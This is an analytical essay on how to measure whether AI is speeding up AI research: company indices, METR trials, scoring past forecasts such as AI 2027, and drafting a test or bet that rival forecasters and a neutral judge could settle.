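By Amdahl's law, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if the 26% took no time at all. To make it go 1.9 times as fast, AI would have to speed up 90% of the work by a factor of about 2.1. That is plausible, since AI helps with nearly everything. But these rough estimates treat a share of tasks as a share of time, and the index doesn't report how much time AI saves on each task.

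Anthropic built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's acknowledgment that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge work done by AI is risky. A more capable model might rate the same records differently, so outside auditors should have people check a sample from each month.

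The index also can't establish whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to a doubling, and its confidence interval includes 2. But one stretch of faster progress since October 2025 isn't enough to call the change sustained, especially because the estimate depends so much on the choice of benchmarks.

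An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that internal coding agents' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%, which have very different implications for how much research AI is doing.

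Spending on agents shows how useful researchers find them, but it doesn't measure output. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's real tasks is a reason for caution, because the 80% horizon grew more slowly on those tasks than METR's trend would suggest. The spending figures and Naam's finding can both be right if researchers are handing over many more tasks of modest length.

Staff surveys provide even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. Under Amdahl's law, research can go several times faster even if people still do a fifth of the work.

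### Trials of AI doing research

A trial can measure AI's contribution to research without relying on researchers' own accounts of it. METR ran one on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, mostly because they spent so much time on ideas that failed. At that rate, one person working for a month would speed up training by roughly 10%.

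AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and let each spend up to $10,000. The contest has an unusually clear score and fast experiments, which should suit AI, so weak results count somewhat against an imminent explosion in AI progress. The evidence is limited, though, because people had found the easy improvements before the models started.

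*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the rest to people. A new model can therefore bring a burst of improvements that soon ends. To test whether newer models can make improvements that earlier ones couldn't, researchers should start each model from code that its predecessor has already optimised, then compare how much each one improves it.

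In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to open-ended research. They gave questions from two unpublished research projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome is consistent with engineering becoming easy while research judgement remains hard.

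Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better decisions about what to do next than Anthropic's human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing the next step inside a project is easier than choosing the project. Toner and colleagues sort AI research tasks into levels, from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Measuring how quickly AI moves from one level to the next might give earlier warning than waiting for it to reach the top.

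### The candidate tests

The table treats the fast view as an acceleration that keeps going, and the slow view as one that stalls or never starts.

| Test | Fast view predicts | Slow view predicts | Who holds the data | When results arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long research projects | AI matches expert teams, including on what to try | AI does the engineering but chooses and interprets badly | Anyone with unpublished projects and enough compute | Months after starting, probably most useful in 2027 |
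| Growth of effective compute | Each model generation improves faster than the last | Pace rises once, then holds or falls | Companies; outsiders only for released models | After two or three generations |
| Staff time | People spend less time on every kind of task | Time moves to review or to new tasks | Companies | Every month |
| Compute allocation | AI designs most experiments | AI writes code, but people design most experiments | Companies; outsiders can estimate broad totals | Every month or quarter |

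A major advantage of month-long projects is that outsiders can run them. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun, a month of one researcher's time costs about $25,000, excluding compute. A trial should give people and AI the same compute for experiments, then repeat some projects with more. AI that needs five times the compute to match a human team may be a capable researcher but still do little to speed up a company short of chips.

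Today's models would probably fail many of these projects, and both sides expect that, so an early failure would change few minds. On METR's trend, models reach a work-month horizon between early 2027 and early 2028. The trial would be most informative around then, which leaves little time if Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Organisers therefore need to collect the projects and the human results beforehand.

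Of the four measures, effective compute is the closest to what forecasters disagree about. The Epoch index has been rising by about 15 points a year. On the AI Futures Project's straight-line assumption, it would rise 30 points a year if the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, and 45 if it tripled. A doubling should be visible even within six months, because the index would rise 15 points instead of 7 or 8. But six months of fast growth would be equally consistent with a temporary spurt. The two sides would also have to agree on the set of benchmarks before looking at the results.

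Companies can supplement the index by measuring how much compute they need to reach a fixed score each year. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately to highly feasible, though a good estimate may require training extra models that the company never uses. They point out that efficiency gains can have several causes, including better data and larger training runs. The measure could also miss a fizzle. For example, a company might need less compute each year to reach 50% on a benchmark while its best score stays at 75%.

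Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers spend their time with software that sorts what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. A shift from coding to checking would be strong evidence of automation, but it wouldn't mean that research had become faster. The software would also miss time researchers spend thinking away from their screens. Many staff may object to being watched, so companies might get better data by tracking a rotating sample of volunteers.

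Headcount data is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A fall in the number of researchers might suggest that AI is replacing them, but both sides could predict more hiring, because people can become more valuable just before full automation, when each of them directs more AI. Changes in researchers' tasks are more useful evidence. If researchers keep taking on tasks that did not exist a year earlier, and AI still can't do them, that favours the expanding-pie view.

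Compute allocation is harder to fake than survey answers, because chips are expensive and companies want to use them well. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI with how much goes to those designed mainly by people. A large shift towards AI-designed experiments would mean that managers trust AI's judgement. Anthropic has already sorted a week's research compute and found that about 6% went to safety, so sorting compute by who designed the experiments looks feasible. The company would need a rule for experiments that people and AI designed together.

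No single measure can show which of the four models is right. The most useful combination is AI's share of the work and the growth of effective compute, tracked over several generations. If growth keeps rising as AI takes over nearly all the work, that would favour an explosion, while falling growth would favour a fizzle. If AI's share stops rising and people are still doing the same few tasks as before, that would point to Amdahl's law. If they are doing new tasks, that would point to an expanding pie. A shortage of chips could look like a fizzle, so companies should report compute growth with the other figures.

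The main obstacle is that companies hold most of the data and have reasons to keep it private. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own staff. Those evaluators could start recording staff time and compute allocation now, while humans still do most of the research, so that later periods can be compared with this one.

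## What past forecasts show when they are scored

New tests of automated research will take months or years to give results, but many forecasts about AI can already be scored. The scores give some idea of who has understood recent progress best. They are weaker evidence of how well someone's forecasts will do once AI carries out most AI research.

### Scores for probabilities, curves and scenarios

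For a probability p that something will happen, the usual penalty is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − x)²

where x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is harsher on confident mistakes. It is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on the first and 1 bit on the second, and lower is better on both.

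In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more gradually. One of the few near-term questions on which their odds differed was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to superforecasters and AI experts in a 2022 tournament. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

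| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |

All of the forecasters did worse than a coin toss because they called the event unlikely and it happened. Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who began with even odds on which of them was the better forecaster should move only to two to one in Yudkowsky's favor. The result didn't settle their argument about jumps in AI progress. Christiano has since become much more alarmed about the speed of progress, and Zvi reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

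The error in an extrapolated trend can be measured as a factor or as a length of time. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given 3.3 hours by February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of 3.6. It would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, about 13 months late.

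METR had noted at the time that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months, which would have given 8 hours, within METR's usual margin of error. So extending the trend worked fairly well for anyone who used only the recent data, but in March 2025 those data covered only a few models.

Scenarios are the hardest forecasts to score. The AI Futures Project measures how fast the events in its scenario are happening compared with the dates it gave. If a scenario puts an event six months after publication and it happens after nine, the pace is 67% of what was predicted.

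That percentage can't be converted to a Brier score, because nobody gave a probability that the pace would fall in any particular range. Scenario writers also expect many of their details to be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the team couldn't just write down the most likely event for each month. If a surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a scenario written that way would never include it, even though it has about an even chance of happening within two years.

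Dates far in the future make this worse. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. It also says that Anthropic would ideally have made intermediate predictions, which people could have checked along the way.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* contains many intermediate predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress through the end of 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

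| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Computer-using assistants | On sale, but few people use them | Much the same |

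Evaluators can score even a simple benchmark forecast differently. The AI Futures Project predicted that the best score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025. It used a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, which is a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) instead used a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and called it "remarkably close". It also gave Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, probably because developers sometimes report a higher figure for runs in which a model makes several attempts.

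The score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

The choice of average matters too. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had mostly kept pace. The team therefore averaged within each category before combining them, so that compute wouldn't dominate the result. A simple rule then turns a pace into a new date:

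new date = publication + (scenario date − publication) / pace

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts around January 2027, 21 months later.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff starts |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | Spring 2028 |
| By category, the team's headline | 65% | Late 2027 |
| All 15 predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
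| All 15 predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 |

The team had a sensible reason for its choice, but a critic could reasonably choose differently, and that would move the date by almost a year. The rule also assumes a single pace throughout the story. When the team allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the 65% pace put the start in mid-2028.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70–90%, using 75% as its working figure. Some of the improvement is real, because revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before and valuations had caught up. But the team had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which *AI 2027* had done badly. So the two grades don't show by themselves that progress sped up.

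The clearer misses in the August grading were in politics and public opinion. *AI 2027* predicted that China's government would merge its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. The largest error was about how many people would name AI as an important issue in a survey. That number had hardly changed.

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, objected to the 65% for another reason. He argued that it mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the most important part of the forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research. He wrote that this speed-up was only 17% of what the team had predicted.

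Kokotajlo replied that the figure is so low because the team had overestimated the initial speed-up. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and the team then lowered its estimate for early 2025. He says the speed-up has grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level.

As a made-up example, suppose the team had thought AI was speeding up research 1.2-fold in early 2025 and predicted 1.5-fold a year later, a gain of 0.3. Suppose it now thinks the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Measured from the original estimate of 1.2, the speed-up grew by 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain. Measured from the corrected estimate of 1.05, it grew by 0.2, or 67% of the predicted gain.

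Lifland worded the result differently, saying the pace was 17% slower than predicted. This was probably a slip, because it would mean 83% of the predicted pace, and the team said in August that this measure lagged far behind the others. He also stressed that nobody can observe the speed-up directly and that the team's figure is an educated guess.

Kokotajlo's reply explains the 17%, but the miss still matters because the explosion in *AI 2027* depends on how large the speed-up is as well as how quickly it grows. Newman's point has weakened since then, though. *AI 2027* predicted a 1.9-fold speed-up by the end of 2026, and in November the team inferred about 1.7-fold from METR's study of Anthropic. If that estimate is right and the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the speed-up has nearly reached the predicted level.

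Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, erred in the other direction by placing some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the 2021 post predicted America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The post also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that mostly did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of how impressive the other predictions were.

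Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he expected AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. One prediction, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

### Surveys and panels

A survey gives many people the same questions, which lets us compare forecasters more directly than a scenario does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

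| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the human experts' level | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
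| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

Well-calibrated forecasters' ranges would have contained the answer about 80% of the time. On benchmarks, the forecasters came close to that, and their medians were also good. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was higher than 87%, the share of its problems that any model had ever solved in Epoch AI's runs. They were much too confident about revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year when many expected it to double or triple. The revenue figure in the survey was a few months old, but Epoch AI estimates that with a current figure they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion.

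The most useful result for this dispute is that people with early and late timelines forecast benchmarks about equally accurately, although the early group, who expected the all-round machines by 2030, made more aggressive forecasts. On the AI research benchmarks, the late group's average score was 0.059 and the early group's was −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

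Since most of these people had early dates, the survey is weak evidence about confirmed sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered a wider range of opinion. Its participants forecast the Olympiad result and scores on three tests of language models. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%. Four independent surprises of that size would be very unlikely, but the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the participants may have made one large mistake.

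Todd finds a similar order in forecasts for the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done well by taking the leaders' predictions for the next six months and expecting them to take six to 18 months to come true, which is between a third of the predicted pace and the full pace.

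Bolder predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it grades as mostly false. It also lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. None did, but the forecast's penalty is only 1.3 bits, far less than the superforecasters' 5.4 on the Olympiad, because the forecaster gave a 40% chance that none would.

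### How forecasters changed their minds

Forecasters can also get credit for how they respond to a wrong forecast. Ajeya Cotra funded a set of tests for AI agents in 2023 and early 2024, and expected models to get nearly full marks in two to three years. By early 2025, they seemed likely to do so in one to one and a half years. She shortened her timelines a great deal, which forecasters who expect fast progress would say was the right response.

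Ege Erdil was surprised in the same direction but changed his forecast less. The world in early 2026 looked to him like one of his faster scenarios from 2023, at about the 75th to 80th percentile. In 2025 he had cut the expected wait for AI to do all remote work from 40 years to 30. Two years had passed since the earlier forecast, so his median date moved eight years earlier.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Earlier date | Later forecast |
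|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Automation of all remote work | 2063 (in 2023) | 2055 (in 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (at the end of 2025) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (at the end of 2025) | Mid-2030 (in April 2026) |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | AI that can fully improve itself | 2028 | 2027 (in October 2026) |

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their dates both earlier and later. Their dates got later during 2025, and by late that year their medians ranged from about 2028 to 2033. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that news reports about the change contained substantial errors.

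In April 2026, the team moved its dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to METR's new task set and the strong results of the latest models. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. METR doesn't measure this threshold, so the change was his own judgement. Lowering it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of his 18-month shift came from that judgement. Anyone scoring the shift would want to record its two parts separately, because new data can check the doubling time long before anyone can check the threshold.

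NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Clark's reasons included mathematical results that looked creative and a new test of research judgement. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 was better than the human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, so the more someone thinks that choice holds back AI research, the less the result should change their view.

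Zvi thinks many of the forecasters who changed their minds in November did so too late. He asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain, and argues that they should have updated months before. If he is right, they had been underreacting to the evidence, because forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way their next update will go. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's record looks better than the records of people who have only ever moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

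Even an honest forecaster can struggle to say whether they were wrong. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster looks back at a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The result was more ambiguous than it first appeared, when the prediction seemed to have clearly failed because AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems.

### One revenue figure, two readings

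Most of these scores are for forecasts of benchmarks, products and revenue over a year or two, and the two sides often expect similar results on those. Newman wrote that the explosive view of AI and the "it's complicated" view don't diverge in their predictions until strong AGI. Lifland objected that there will be a lot of evidence before then, though people will have to interpret it carefully, and Newman changed his sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge much.

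One of Newman's readers described *AI 2027* as two stories, a fairly ordinary one up to early 2027 and then an enormous break. So far, forecasters have been able to score only the first. A good score is some evidence in the team's favour, because a team that had badly misjudged 2025 would deserve less trust about 2027. But a sceptic can accept a pace of 75%, or even 100%, up to the end of 2026 and still expect no break.

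Both sides can claim the same revenue result as support. In 2023 Erdil expected a single AI company to earn perhaps $30 billion a year within a decade. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Wiblin. *AI 2027* was much closer, forecasting $55 billion for the leading company in 2026. Kokotajlo treats revenue as strong evidence because it directly relates to what AI can do in the real world.

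OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year when Newman wrote. He considers that remarkable for so young a technology, but he thinks models as capable as their benchmark scores suggest should be earning far more. He takes the shortfall as a sign that the models have weaknesses the benchmarks miss, or that businesses find them hard to use.

*AI 2027* forecast revenue clearly better than Erdil did. But Erdil also predicted that a company could earn this much without transforming the economy, and that prediction still stands. Newman's reading is harder to score because he gave no figure for what the models should earn. Revenue could distinguish between the two views only if each side said beforehand how high or low it would have to be to prove that side wrong.

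## How to write and run the agreed test

Kokotajlo and Erdil found a question over dinner that comes close to a test both would accept. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, and the question was how soon AI assistants could replace the engineers needed for most of them, with Kokotajlo still designing the experiments and interpreting the results. Kokotajlo thought they probably could within 4 years, while Erdil thought they probably couldn't within 15.

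The question is promising because it concerns work that somebody wants done, the two expected different answers, and AI companies would find it hard to train their models on ideas in one philosopher's notes. The two also agreed that whoever did worse would move towards the other's view. But they fixed hardly any of the terms, so a third party couldn't judge the result. A complete agreement settles eight terms in advance: the claim, the measure, the threshold, the date, the judge, the data source, what happens if the measure fails, and the update each side promises for each outcome.

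### Claim, measure and threshold

A question should make only one claim. The fourth stage of Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario included several. It required more productive AI researchers, a model that kept learning from customers' data, and millions of people who let AI handle their passwords and errands. When people returned to the scenario a few years later, many programmers were treating AI as a co-worker, but it was less clear that anyone else was, and models still didn't truly learn as they went. They ended up placing the world somewhere between stages 3 and 4, so nobody could say whether Erdil should make the update he had promised.

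Both sides should also approve the wording in writing. Kokotajlo rightly posted his summary of the dinner and asked Erdil whether it was accurate. Written approval matters even more when one side rewrites the other's forecast. Anthropic predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research rewrote this as a checkable prediction in an article explaining why its author was sceptical. If AI misses the rewritten target, Anthropic can reply that it never agreed to that target.

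The measure is what the judge will count. Nobody can count "most of these ideas" without a list, and Kokotajlo might come to favour ideas that AI handles well. Each side could instead submit 20 experiments. A referee would remove any that an experienced engineer couldn't finish in a month, then draw 20 of the rest at random. Kokotajlo and several other people who don't code would work through them with AI, spending no more than it would cost to hire engineers. They could explain, ask questions and reject results, but they couldn't edit code or ask a person for technical help.

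These conditions have to stay the same if the test is repeated. AI Village, a project that gives AI models real-world jobs, has changed its conditions too much to show a clear trend. Its models raised $2,000 for charity and organised a park event that drew 23 people, but Wiblin found the results especially hard to summarise because the jobs, models and technical set-up had all changed.

The agreement should also specify which kind of human the AI will be compared with. Eli and colleagues explain that their joint prediction about flight bookings compares AI with a travel agent, who might book an inconvenient flight to Paris but wouldn't send the customer to London instead. Without that comparison, one side could count an awkward departure time as a failure.

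A threshold has to be something a judge can observe. The AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder doesn't meet this condition. No company is likely to face a choice between its human engineers and its coding AI, so a judge would have to guess which it would keep.

For the engineer test, the threshold could be 14 successes in 20 experiments. If the experiments are independent, an AI that succeeds half the time would pass only 6% of the time, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would pass 91% of the time. If the threshold were 11, the smallest number that counts as "most", the weaker AI would pass 41% of the time.

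The agreement also has to define what counts as a successful experiment. Kokotajlo once predicted that AI would write research papers on its own about two years before it could do AI research reliably, and that the early papers would often be buggy and almost always unimportant. If the test only counted finished experiments, an AI could pass it before it could do reliable research. An experiment should count only if two engineers, who don't know whether a person or an AI built it, can rerun the code and find no error that would change the conclusion.

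### From the date to the promised update

"Within 4 years" needs a starting date. If Kokotajlo and Erdil counted from late 2023, when their written dialogue took place, the period ends in late 2027. If AI first managed the work in 2031, both Kokotajlo's "probably within 4" and Erdil's "probably not within 15" would look wrong. They could avoid this by each giving the probability that AI will manage the work by the end of each year.

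In the original version, Kokotajlo is the user, the judge and one of the two sides. A better judge would be someone with no stake in the result, whom both sides pay the same amount whatever happens. The two sides should also name a substitute judge. The judge will need full records, so participants should save every conversation, bill and version of the code.

If a test relies on published figures, the agreement should state the source, the starting value and the date on which that value was correct. This is to avoid using an out-of-date figure, like the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey.

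Published measurements can also change after a question has closed. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reproduces METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, an "extremely noisy" 14.5 hours with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. After METR corrected its method in March, the estimate was 12 hours. A bet on whether the model had passed 14 hours would have had different winners in February and March unless the two sides had agreed whether corrections count.

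Forecasters who use METR's horizons should ask about growth over several models. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa explains that the important numbers were the long-run trend and its extrapolation, not the exact horizon of any one model. Writing tasks and timing people were so expensive that the team did only as much as it needed to get a sufficiently robust result.

The engineer test could also fail because the experiments are badly designed. To check for this, human engineers should attempt a sample of them, and the judge should void the test if the engineers fail on more than a quarter of the sample.

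The last term is the size of the update. In the original version, the loser only has to move "towards" the winner, which could mean one percentage point or thirty. Suppose Kokotajlo's "probably" meant a 70% chance within 4 years, and Erdil gave a 40% chance within 15. If the yearly chance stays constant, Erdil's forecast implies 13% within 4 years. Success by then would be about 5.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's forecast as on Erdil's, and failure would be about 2.9 times as likely on Erdil's. Someone who trusted both forecasts equally at first should put 85% of their trust in Kokotajlo's after a success, or 74% in Erdil's after a failure.

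The original dispute was about when remote work will be automated, so each forecaster should also publish the date he would give if the test succeeds and the date he would give if it fails. Erdil might write, for example, that success would move his median from 2055 to 2045.

| Term | Original version | Version a third party could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI can stand in for Kokotajlo's engineers | AI can build small machine-learning experiments for people who don't code |
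| Measure | "Most of these ideas" | 20 experiments, drawn at random from both sides' lists |
| Threshold | AI is "basically substituting" for engineers | 14 of 20 pass a blind check by two engineers |
| Date | Within 4 years, or not within 15 | 30 November 2027, with probabilities for later years |
| Judge | Kokotajlo, in effect | A referee with no stake in the result |
| Data source | None named | Saved conversations, code and bills |
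| If the measure fails | No rule | Void if engineers fail on more than a quarter of a sample |
| Update | Loser moves towards winner | Each side publishes its new dates for both outcomes beforehand |

Kokotajlo would probably win the rewritten test, since AI agents already did all the engineering in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues. The test would be worth running to settle the old question, but forecasters would learn little from it, because both sides should now expect AI to pass. A harder version would also require AI to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

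### Money and reputation

Some forecasters back their claims with public bets. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, have bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Both sides of a public bet risk embarrassment as well as money, so both have a reason to write the terms carefully.

Money is a poor stake if one side expects it to lose its value. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of transformative AI by some date and bets $1,000 on it at even odds. The expected gain is $600. But if money would keep only a tenth of its value after transformative AI arrives, the bet has an expected loss of $120.

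The sceptic could get round this by paying first. For example, the sceptic hands over $1,000 now, and the other forecaster pays back $2,000 in two years if the world still looks normal. But a bank lending at 10% a year would want only $1,210 back. The other forecaster would do better to borrow from the bank, because that loan costs less if money keeps its value, and neither debt matters if money becomes worthless.

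One commenter on a forum post about the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against early dates. The commenter accepted that such a bet doesn't work for people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, but called that view extreme. Everyone else, they argued, should borrow from banks until another loan isn't worth having, and then take the bet too. This makes sense only if the bank stops lending or raises its rate while the person still wants to borrow more. The bet in the example amounts to a loan at 41% a year, and someone who no longer wants to borrow at 10% won't want to borrow at 41%.

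The problem is much smaller for a bet on an early sign of transformation, such as the engineer test, because whoever won in November 2027 could probably still spend the money.

Forecasters can also compete on scores. On the logarithmic score, Kokotajlo, who forecast 70%, would lose 0.5 bits if the engineer test ended in success and 1.7 if it ended in failure. Erdil, who forecast 13%, would lose 2.9 bits or 0.2. Scores penalise overconfidence and don't depend on the future value of money. One result is weak evidence of skill, though, so scores work best over many questions.

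Reputation is a stronger incentive if both sides publish in advance the statements they would make if they lost. But making excuses may hurt a forecaster's reputation little if their friends all agree with them, so it would help if a few respected colleagues on each side also signed the terms.

### Getting the data out of companies

The most informative evidence about automated research is inside AI companies. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* describes the ideal signal as observed productivity, meaning whether companies are making discoveries faster internally. This signal may not be visible until it is too late to act.

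For now, outsiders depend mainly on information that companies volunteer. Toner and colleagues say it is patchy because companies often have little incentive to collect it, much of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer to share figures that help them attract investment.

Even accurate figures can give the wrong impression. Claude Mythos Preview's 64% success rate against Anthropic's researchers could be mistaken for superhuman judgement, but Wiblin points out that Anthropic had picked cases in which the researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction. In cases where they thought they had made a strong decision, the AI had a better idea only 20% of the time. The judges were also AI models, although they could see how each direction had turned out.

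Productivity estimates depend just as much on the question asked. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's staff surveys gave a coding speed-up of 1.25-fold and, seven months later, 4-fold. It also cites a private estimate of 1.7-fold for all AI research labour. The 4-fold and 1.7-fold figures could both be right, because coding is only part of research. If an agreement mentioned "the speed-up from AI" without saying which one, each side could claim to have won.

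Independent evaluators could fix the selection problem by choosing a random sample of research decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. The outside groups Anthropic plans to admit could do this and also run the agreed tests on models the company hasn't released.

An audit is better suited to records that companies could keep routinely. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including the share of research spending that goes to computing and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. The list could be especially informative because a company that lets AI start large experiments unsupervised risks wasting computing time if the AI's judgement is poor. An auditor could also compare the list with the company's system logs.

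Disclosure rules could make such evidence available from every company. Toner and colleagues say the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a transparency law, reveal little about how far companies have automated research. They suggest companies could report details to the government and a summary to the public. They also warn that strict legal duties could lead companies' lawyers to restrict what staff now share informally.

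Publishing only industry totals, as Chan and colleagues suggest, could hide the result of a test. If one of three companies doubled its pace and the other two didn't change, the average would rise by only a third. A judge could instead see each company's figures in confidence and publish only whether any of them passed the threshold.

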